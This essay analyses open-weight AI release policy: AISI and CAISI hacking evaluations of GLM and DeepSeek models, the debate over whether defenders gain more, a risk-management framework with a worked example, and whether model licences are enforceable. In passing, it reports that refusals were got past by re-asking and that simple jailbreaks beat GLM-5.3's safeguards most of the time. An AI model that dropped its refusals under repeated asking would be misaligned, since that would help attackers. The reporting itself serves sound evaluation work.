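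The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's main example has 32 steps across about 20 machines, which the institute thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few ranges. A model that knows enough about hacking may also get stuck because it plans badly over long periods.

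Safeguards barely affected the results. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Open-weight models were also cheaper. One full run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker, or a defender looking for flaws, can therefore make many more attempts on a fixed budget, which partly makes up for the models' lower ability.

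Other measurements give similar results, but the size of the gap depends on what is measured. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on cyber tasks. On overall capability, it rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

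AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get comparable tools without safeguards. This supports publishing models that are no longer at the frontier, but it counts against publishing the best model as soon as it is finished, because defenders would then have no head start.

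### GLM-5.3 as evidence on the other side

AISI warned that its July figure could not predict whether open-weight models would match a large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic's researchers published their tests of it in late September, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do.

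On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits (working attacks) in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, did so in 56 of 410, a difference small enough to be chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, in a separate test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees. On Anthropic's own, harder benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in only 4% of 100 tasks, but its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had not succeeded at any of them.

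Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that closed models are no safer than open ones because people jailbreak them too. It covers only the techniques Anthropic chose to try, and a patient attacker might find others that work.

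Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside checks are useful. In October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems. The independent tests support Anthropic's account of the model's ability, but they also show that the strongest closed models remain well ahead on long attacks.

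Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. The disagreement is over whether defenders need an open release to get that help. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fixes to widely used software also protect people outside the programme. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access too, but published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is far less useful to defenders than the roughly four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

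However, such a programme directly helps only the organisations that a company selects, and many small hospitals and town councils will never be chosen. They can benefit from repairs to common software, but nobody in the programme is likely to check these organisations' own systems for flaws. A cheap open-weight model may be the best tool available to them, if they have staff who can use it.

### Biology, where defence may be slow

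In Anthropic's statement, Amodei agrees with much of the July letter, including that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compares this with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

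The July letter does not answer this objection. Its signatories argue that defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to threats, but they are discussing cybersecurity, where a fix can reach millions of machines within days of being written. Designing a vaccine faster would help, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of patients.

Howard comes closest to a reply in his 2023 essay, where he proposes protecting the equipment and facilities an attacker would need. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, for example, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller and less intrusive one than restricting all the world's computers. He adds that AI should be able to help find the weak points, since an AI cannot exploit equipment it cannot identify.

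This is a sensible reply because it avoids the race between virus and vaccine. But it works only if every practical route to a weapon passes through something people can secure, and Amodei is worried about widely available materials. It also requires someone to finish the work before a sufficiently capable open-weight model exists, and finding a weak point is much quicker than replacing equipment in thousands of laboratories. Amodei's claim is uncertain too. He presents it as a worry about future models, and an attacker would still face the practical obstacles that have defeated earlier groups. The testing he wants before release would be one way to check the claim.

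### Commercial interests

Almost everyone prominent in this dispute stands to gain from one outcome. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open-weight models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Amazon has an open-weight model of its own. Hugging Face distributes such models, so its account of the July break-in also advertises what it offers, although its caveat about safeguards does not. Signatories such as the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks might profit from cheaper tools, and perhaps also from greater fear of attack.

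Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open-weight rivals threaten that business. Critics accused it of trying to shield itself from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. He noted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which had never been his goal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya remains critical, noting that Anthropic sells to the US government and defence sector and arguing that the company's warnings about China concern which state has the capability rather than safety.

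A company's interests do not always predict its position, however. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Signing committed them to little, since the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model. The companies' general statements deserve less weight than results that others can repeat, and the results from Anthropic, Irregular and CAISI on GLM-5.3's hacking ability agree. No comparable set of tests exists for the claim that open release helps defenders more.

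### What would show that defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can gain unequally from the same model. Suppose attackers need 10 days to exploit a new flaw and defenders need 30 days to fix it everywhere, so that systems are exposed for 20 days. If a model halves both times, exposure falls to 10 days and defenders benefit. But if it cuts the attackers' time to one day and the defenders' time only to 25, because people still have to test and install the update, exposure rises to 24 days. The outcome depends on which steps the model speeds up, and it may do little to speed up installing updates.

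Existing tests mostly measure how much models help attackers. AISI's ranges, for instance, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A better experiment would put attackers and defenders on the same realistic network and vary who has the open-weight model: neither side, one side or both. If attackers succeeded less often when both sides had it than when neither did, that would be good evidence that defenders gain more from it.

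The experiment would need another arm, in which defenders use a closed model under a trusted-access programme and attackers have only older open-weight models, because that is closer to the real alternative to open release. If defenders did just as well in that arm, the case for open release would have to rest on arguments about the organisations that such programmes leave out, or about competition and the distribution of power.

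Evidence from real attacks would be more convincing but harder to collect. Researchers could count the flaws that defenders fix with open-weight models, since defenders have reason to report their successes. Attackers don't report theirs, and Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs which model had attacked it. A comparison of known cases would therefore favour openness even if attackers were gaining more. It would be better to track how soon attackers exploit a disclosed flaw and how long organisations take to install the fix, since neither requires knowing which model anyone used. If patching times shrank faster than exploitation times after releases such as GLM-5.3, defenders would probably be gaining, though researchers would have to separate the effect of open-weight models from that of closed models improving over the same months.

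In biology, defenders would have to show, in exercises with harmless substitutes, that they could block nearly all attempts to obtain the necessary materials, or could detect and contain an outbreak without waiting years for a vaccine. Success in cybersecurity would not establish either ability.

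## The argument that rules can be enforced at other points

Some people accept that a developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, but think rules can still work if they apply earlier or to someone else. Before release, only the developer has the weights, and the developer is usually a company that a government can find. After release, many people still get the model through a few websites and cloud companies, which can set their own conditions.

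The fullest statement of this view is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues published in November 2026. The contributors work for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and for Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They adapted an earlier framework for advanced models in general, which manages moderately risky models by checking who the users are, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model runs. A developer cannot do any of this for copies that other people hold, so Tse and colleagues concentrate on decisions before release and on the companies that later host or adapt the model.

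### Four dimensions, four kinds of actor, three zones

The framework applies only to open-weight models whose risky abilities are close to the best available. It has four dimensions for judging how dangerous a release would be:

- **Deployment environment:** where the model runs, for what purpose and under whose oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, human error and flaws in the model itself.
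- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible once its safeguards are gone.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three together determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. A release is too dangerous when it creates more risk than the society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable next year, if companies that make DNA to order start screening their orders before then.

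Tse and colleagues divide threat sources into four tiers. Ordinary users run the model as released, perhaps with published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit it on a single server. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own. A developer that keeps its weights closed can choose which of these actors get access, but an open release reaches all of them at once. Ordinary users can then download a version that a professional team has already stripped of its safeguards.

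The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it publishes the weights, provided the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have deliberately made harmful. In the yellow zone, it restricts the release or proceeds in stages, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or by hosting the model while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a developer discovers only after publication that its model belongs in the red zone, other organisations have to deal with the consequences.

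### Why the threshold is lower for an open model

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They recommend an overall judgement rather than a formula, but a simple calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose *N* groups a year attempt some attack with a model's help, safeguards stop a fraction *b* of them, and each of the rest succeeds with probability *c*. Then:

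expected successful attacks = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *c*

Suppose *N* is 1,000 and society could cope with ten successful attacks a year. If a closed developer's filters and bans stop 90% of the groups, the model stays within that limit as long as *c* is no more than 10%. If the model's weights are public and attackers remove every safeguard, *b* is zero and the highest acceptable *c* is 1%. If open release also leads another 1,000 groups to try, that maximum falls to 0.5%.

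Tse and colleagues concede that closed models' safeguards also fail in practice, so how much lower the threshold should be for open models depends on how well closed safeguards work. If closed safeguards stop only half the groups, the highest acceptable *c* for a closed model is 2%, twice the figure for an open one. Weak closed safeguards are a reason to be stricter with closed models, not more lenient with open ones. Tse and colleagues also allow that the threshold for open models could rise over time if many outside researchers find and fix problems.

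The developer also has to measure *c* without the safeguards. Tse and colleagues want developers to fine-tune their own models for harmful tasks before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so tests with the safeguards in place would be more misleading for those models.

### An invented model near the threshold

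Suppose a company has finished a coding model called Heron. With its refusals intact, Heron gives an attacker a 0.5% chance of success. The company's security team then removes the refusals and trains Heron for hacking, and the chance rises to 3%. The number of groups and the tolerable number of attacks are the same as before.

If the company keeps Heron closed, 100 groups get past its safeguards and about three succeed, which is within the limit. If it publishes the weights, all 1,000 groups can use the stripped version and about 30 succeed. Heron is therefore safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish, even though its capability is the same in both cases. A company that tested only the intact model would expect five successes and publish the weights.

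Heron belongs in the yellow zone if something can reduce the risk before the company releases the weights. The company might host the model and let security firms use it to look for flaws in common software. If hospitals and other likely victims install enough of the resulting fixes to cut an attacker's chance of success from 3% to 0.8%, the expected number of successes falls to eight, and the company can release the weights. If nothing is likely to help, Heron belongs in the red zone.

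The answer would change again if someone else had already published an equally capable model, because Heron would then add little. Tse and colleagues allow for this by asking for the most intensive testing when an open release would exceed the best closed models, and much lighter checks when it is well behind them. They also want developers to review the total risk periodically, since small increases can add up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) similarly calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if attackers have a substitute for one of them or defenders can make better use of it.

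Nobody has reliable values for these quantities in real life, so two honest teams could follow the framework and put Heron in different zones. A company that wants to publish also has a reason to prefer the estimate that supports publishing.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as a practical example of a staged release. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for about two weeks of further testing and safety work.

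During this period, selected security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai added monitoring, further refusal training and filters for risky requests, and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told them he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

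Z.ai published the full weights on August 25, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, or on August 28, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). After that, the filters, monitoring and list of verified users applied only to copies run by Z.ai or a cooperative host. Z.ai had acknowledged before the release that it could not control how people modified or used the model. The released weights included the refusal training, but Anthropic and Irregular later tested it and found it a weak barrier.

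The delay also did not cover a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions that Z.ai released Flash's weights before the full model's. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times, by noze's count. Flash later produced a working exploit for about $20 in Anthropic's tests.

Outsiders can't easily judge what the two weeks of testing achieved. The model card lists scores for hacking ability but no results from safety tests. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but their source is Z.ai's own announcement of August 14, which came before the release. Still, the delay was a real disadvantage for a company competing on speed, and it gave partners some time to look for flaws.

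Z.ai also tried to place a rule on hosts. Under its licence for the full model, any company that sells access to AI models and whose group has revenue above $10 billion a year must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Smaller hosts and anyone who runs a private copy need no review.

### Amodei's alternative to a ban

In the July 2026 statement that Anthropic published, Dario Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban on open-weight models. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not the weights are open. He argues that China makes too few chips to train stronger models without American chips. With fewer chips, developers beyond the reach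 of US law would also produce fewer capable models.

Amodei's second measure is to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for a shortage of chips. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

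Both measures are meant to limit who can build a dangerous model. Neither would affect an American or European developer that trained a model with its own chips and data and then published the weights.

Amodei's third measure would require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He wants the tests to determine whether open-weight models are more dangerous, rather than have officials assume it in advance.

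Amodei's statement does not say what should happen to a model that does badly, or whether open and closed models should face the same limit. Heron would score 3% on the test whichever way the company planned to release it. A single limit of 10% would allow the company to publish Heron's weights, while a single limit of 1% would stop it from even hosting the model. Amodei's proposal therefore needs the same test for every model but a stricter limit for those whose weights will be public, something like the lower threshold that Tse and colleagues recommend.

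David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, where large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The exemption for weaker models partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't help a small company that has built a very capable model. Such a company could lose most of its lead during a long test.

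### Who makes the developer stop

Testing keeps weights private only if someone sees the results and decides against publishing, and under the framework the developer makes that decision. Z.ai chose its own partners and deadline for GLM-5.3. It was also free to disregard OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, when he warned on August 17 about open-weight models with such strong cyber skills.

Other developers need not hold back at all. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The review by Paskov and colleagues found that most families of open-weight models met none of the proposed evaluation practices, which suggests that Meta's case was not unusual. A rule that applies before release is therefore also a human convention, and it binds only developers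 who accept it or are forced to follow it.

The best answer is that there are far fewer developers to persuade or compel. If ten companies can build a certain kind of dangerous model and each has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, there is a 60% chance that all of them will. To get the same chance from 100,000 holders, each would need about a 99.9995% chance of keeping it. Developers are also easier to watch, because they need many chips and usually want customers. Amodei's first two measures would help keep the number of developers small, although it will probably grow as training gets cheaper.

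Testers can sometimes examine a model without the developer's government requiring it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, the British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. Tests like this can support a release as well as count against one. But neither government could have ordered Moonshot to keep the weights private if the result had been alarming.

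Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible, since China would suffer from them too. Z.ai's part in the framework slightly supports his view, because it shows a leading Chinese developer endorsing the principle that some models should stay unpublished. It is much weaker evidence that Z.ai would accept a long delay while a competitor went ahead.

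Hosting sites and cloud companies could catch some of what developers miss. Tse and colleagues call them the main remaining place to check identities and monitor use, but acknowledge that limits on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a derivative. Casper and colleagues add that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find models that break their rules.

Even a rule that some developers ignore can delay the release of a dangerous model. Suppose three companies become able to publish one, the first in January, the second in March and the third in June. If only the first holds back, the public gets such a model in March, two months later than otherwise. If the first two hold back, the delay is five months. For comparison, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The extra months help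 only if defenders use them. If Heron's release comes five months late but hospitals have installed none of the fixes, the expected number of successful attacks is still 30 a year.

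## Whether licences and use policies bind anyone

A developer that has published its weights cannot enforce its rules by closing a user's account, but it can still sue. Its chances of winning depend on whether the rules rest on copyright, a contract, or neither.

### How a written rule becomes binding

Copyright lets an author stop others from copying a work. A copyright licence permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks a condition loses that permission. Further copying is then an infringement, and the author can sue even someone who never agreed to the licence. Much open-source software relies on this mechanism, which a US appeals court upheld in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

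A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Online, people usually agree by clicking to accept the terms or by continuing after fair notice of them. But a contract can cover promises that have nothing to do with copying.

An acceptable use policy has no legal force by itself. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers, who made them binding by including them in a copyright licence or terms of service. The 12 developers that had published the weights of their main models banned an average of 24.5 kinds of use, compared with 20 for the others. One possible reason, Klyman suggests, is that a ban may have fewer drawbacks for a developer that often can't enforce it against individual users.

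### From MIT to Llama

Neither the MIT licence nor Apache 2.0 restricts what people may use the software for. The MIT licence, which is 166 words long, lets people do almost anything with the software if they keep the copyright notice and accept that there is no warranty, as Seth Hays of the think tank CEPA explains. Apache 2.0 adds rules on intellectual property and requires users to note their changes.

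Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, allow similar copying and modification but add a list of forbidden uses, usually about 13, such as discrimination and disinformation. Developers sometimes edit this list, so the rules can differ between RAILs. Hays found that a DeepSeek licence left out a restriction on using the model in law enforcement and asylum decisions, while Tencent added a ban on uses that disrespect the "moral standards of other countries or regions".

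Other developers write their own terms. Meta's licence for Llama includes a policy against uses such as making biological or nuclear weapons, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Some versions have a special rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and Llama 4's licence withholds rights to its multimodal features from people and companies based in the European Union. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition, which concerns credit for the model rather than harmful uses.

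| Licence | Main conditions | Would using the model for fraud break the licence? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices | No |
| RAIL | Follow the list of forbidden uses and pass it on with each copy | Yes |
| Llama's custom licence | Follow Meta's use policy, as well as its commercial terms | Yes |
| Kimi K2's modified MIT licence | Keep the notices; very large commercial products must also credit the model | No |

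Fraud is a crime under any of these licences. The table shows only whether the developer would have a complaint of its own.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that most such terms would be hard to enforce in the United States. They start by asking whether developers have any copyright in their weights.

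US copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an algorithm then sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and it usually denies the person who wrote the prompt copyright in the picture. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because the developer gives general directions and the process determines the result. They also regard weights as largely functional, a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright excludes methods of operation.

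A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads a model also copies all the weights, whereas many defendants in software cases had copied only a functional part of a program. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. The distinction is good, but a judge might still find enough human creativity in the design of the training. No precedent has settled the matter, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

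The developer's other intellectual property is of little help in enforcing a licence. Most of its training data belongs to other people, and the United States has no separate right in databases. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the model, but users can easily switch to other software. A developer could also claim that the weights contain text of its own that the model has memorised, but that argument would be awkward for a company while writers and musicians are suing it for storing their work in the same way.

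A German court has accepted a version of that argument from musicians. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics, holding that a model contains a copy of a work once the work is in its parameters. It also reports that a British ruling days earlier had held that AI models are not infringing copies. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) discusses a preliminary ruling on the music generator Suno, in which a Munich court returned to the question in July 2026. Neither Munich ruling was final when these accounts appeared. Both concern the rights of songwriters, and while they might give songwriters some control over copies of a model, they don't make the developer the owner of its weights.

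Even if copyright protects the weights, it might not cover every rule on their use. In one line of US cases, breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected with the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying and adaptation. A ban on publishing a version of the model with its refusals removed is fairly clearly connected with those rights, but a ban on writing fraudulent emails might not be, and the developer would then need a contract to enforce it.

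If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the threat to withdraw a licence is also much weaker, because a user who doesn't need permission loses little when it ends. For example, OpenMDW 1.1, a licence for AI models that the Open Source Initiative was reviewing in August 2026, ends a user's licence if the user sues the licensor for copyright infringement, as participants discuss in *For Approval*.

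### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption often applies even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress left that material free for the public to use. If a company could forbid copying it simply by posting terms on a website, the company would gain a right that Congress had denied it.

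Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that its contract claim amounted to a copyright claim. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, similarly rejected claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that collected and sold public posts, writing that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system".

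The best precedent for developers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database of telephone listings. The court reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract affects only the people who make it, while copyright applies to everyone. Several other appeals courts take the same approach. The case resembles a dispute over weights quite closely, since telephone listings are a standard example of material that copyright does not protect, and weights may not be protected either.

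Henderson and Lemley think the kind of term matters too. Bans on using a model to build a competitor are the most vulnerable, because they restrict copying and competition directly. Safety terms have a better chance. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, protects privacy and reputation, and many courts allow a contract claim if an extra element like this makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Judge Alsup said that state privacy laws fall outside his reasoning.

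A developer would therefore have its best case in a court that follows *ProCD*, against a company that clicked to accept a narrow safety term and then clearly broke it. Henderson and Lemley accept that such a term might survive, but say it is still not obvious what remedy the developer could get. The developer would also have to discover the violation, which is difficult if the company runs the model on its own machines.

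### People who never agreed

Suppose a developer makes everyone who downloads its model click to accept a ban on fraud. Ana accepts, fine-tunes the model and uploads her version without the terms. Ben downloads Ana's version and uses it to defraud people.

If the ban is only a contract, the developer may have a claim against Ana, depending on what she promised about sharing the model, but it has no contract with Ben. If the developer owns a copyright in the weights, however, Ben may be infringing it by copying them without a valid licence, even if he has never heard of the developer. Copyright therefore matters most for people like Ben, who have no contract with the developer.

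Versions like Ana's are common. Henderson and Lemley found that the official downloads of Llama and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, required users to click to accept the licence, but that people regularly re-uploaded the models with the licence changed or missing. RAILs are meant to solve this by requiring anyone who shares a model to pass its restrictions on. Klyman cites the objection that people who share a model under a RAIL don't have to enforce its restrictions against the next user, and that the original developer can't sue that user for violations.

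The developer might also turn to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works, and could argue that refusal training is such a lock. But the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting around a model's guardrails is not circumvention under the act. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes a later US decision that took a similarly narrow view of robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. The court likened the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. A refusal is harder to ignore than a sign, but Ben already has all the weights, so the developer has not locked him out of anything.

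The federal law against computer hacking faces a similar problem. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that a person who has lawful access to a computer system does not break this law merely by misusing that access. Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to call it hacking when someone fine-tunes a model that the developer gave them.

### Lawsuits and legal notices

Developers have rarely tested these arguments. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, although many people had openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, sued the operators of websites that did this. In March 2023 Meta asked hosting sites to remove unofficial copies of the first Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and people contested its requests.

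AI companies have a reason to avoid suing users who break their terms. Most train their models on other people's websites, sometimes in breach of those websites' own terms. If a company sued and won, it would strengthen the websites' claims against it, and if it lost, every user would see that its terms were unenforceable. As long as nobody sues, the company can at least benefit from the uncertainty about whether such terms are binding.

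No court appears to have enforced a use policy against the holder of an open-weight model in 2025 or 2026 either. The clearest step towards enforcement by a developer came in May 2026, when Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, a small group that works with models people run on their own hardware. The legal grounds are not fully public, but *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* suggests the notice probably concerns Llama's licence. Such a notice can make a small project back down without a court ruling on whether the licence is valid.

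Two disputes in March 2026 were about credit. Cursor, which makes coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Willison notes that Moonshot had applied its attribution rule for very large products since Kimi K2. But Moonshot then described Cursor's use as part of an authorised commercial partnership, according to *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026). Nobody had filed a lawsuit by the end of the month. The other dispute involved DeepSeek's V3, whose MIT licence requires almost nothing except that users keep the licence notice. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the licence file before launching a model built on V3.

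Yuskeselieva blames part of the problem on cloud services. A company that uses an open-weight model through an intermediary may still have duties under the licence without ever seeing it.

Suing a known business partner over a licence is easier than suing someone who downloaded openly released weights. The legal publisher Fastcase licensed its database of court decisions to a company called Alexi for a limited purpose. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a complaint in which Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the data to train a commercial AI product. Alexi denies that this was a breach. Fastcase can name the other party, point to a negotiated agreement and examine a product on public sale. A developer that lets anyone download its weights usually has none of these advantages.

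### Most popular models have no binding policy

These arguments matter only for models that have use rules. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. They found an explicit licence for 85.0% of the models but a use policy for only 21.2%. Standard permissive terms covered 61.4%, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63).

The share of models with a use policy depends partly on how one counts Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba publishes a usage policy on its website, but neither the models' licences nor their model cards (the pages that describe them on Hugging Face) mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out. Including it would raise the share to about 40%. But a policy that users never see is unlikely to bind them, so the lower figure is a better guide to what a court might enforce.

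Qwen's usage policy also conflicts with its licences. Most of the models are released under Apache 2.0, which gives everyone broad rights to use, change and share the work. The licence's full list of conditions for sharing does not include a ban on particular uses. If Alibaba accused a company of breaking the usage policy, the company could answer that Alibaba had already given it permission, without that restriction, in the licence attached to the model. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides the policy in such cases. Alibaba would probably need to show that the company had separately agreed to the policy.

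A derivative can also be subject to two sets of terms. DeepSeek trained some smaller models by distillation, starting from other companies' models, and released them under the MIT licence. The licences of the original models still apply, so a user who reads only DeepSeek's licence could easily miss the stricter rules.

Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models, with a use policy attached as part of the licence. This would remove the conflict between the licence and the policy. It would not create a copyright in the weights or an agreement with people who get a copy elsewhere, and developers would still have to detect violations. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult and also want hosting sites to act against models that people repeatedly misuse.

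### How restrictions fade from view

Rules attached to an original model also tend to disappear as people modify it. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,142,823 model repositories that were on Hugging Face in October 2025. It identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on use and traced 133,812 descendants within ten steps. A fine-tuned version of a model is one step from the original, and a compressed copy of that version is two.

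They then checked whether each descendant still showed evidence of a restriction, such as a licence that listed forbidden uses. The share that did so halved about every 1.31 steps. In symbols, the fitted share after *h* steps is:

share with a visible restriction = 2^(−*h*/1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues used an automatic classifier to read the licences. In a test on 200 licences, 96% of those it marked as restrictive really were, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones. Errors of this size could shift the percentages but would not explain such a steep decline.

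Their "governance horizon" of seven steps is the point at which fewer than 20% of descendants have enough public evidence for an auditor to determine their status. The share was 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. An auditor can sometimes determine a model's status even after a restriction has disappeared. If someone fine-tunes a restricted model and labels the result MIT, the auditor can compare the two licences and see the conflict. But the auditor cannot tell what applies if the new version has no licence information.

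Only 38% of models had enough evidence after a single step. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell again. The term could therefore wrongly suggest that auditing works well for six generations.

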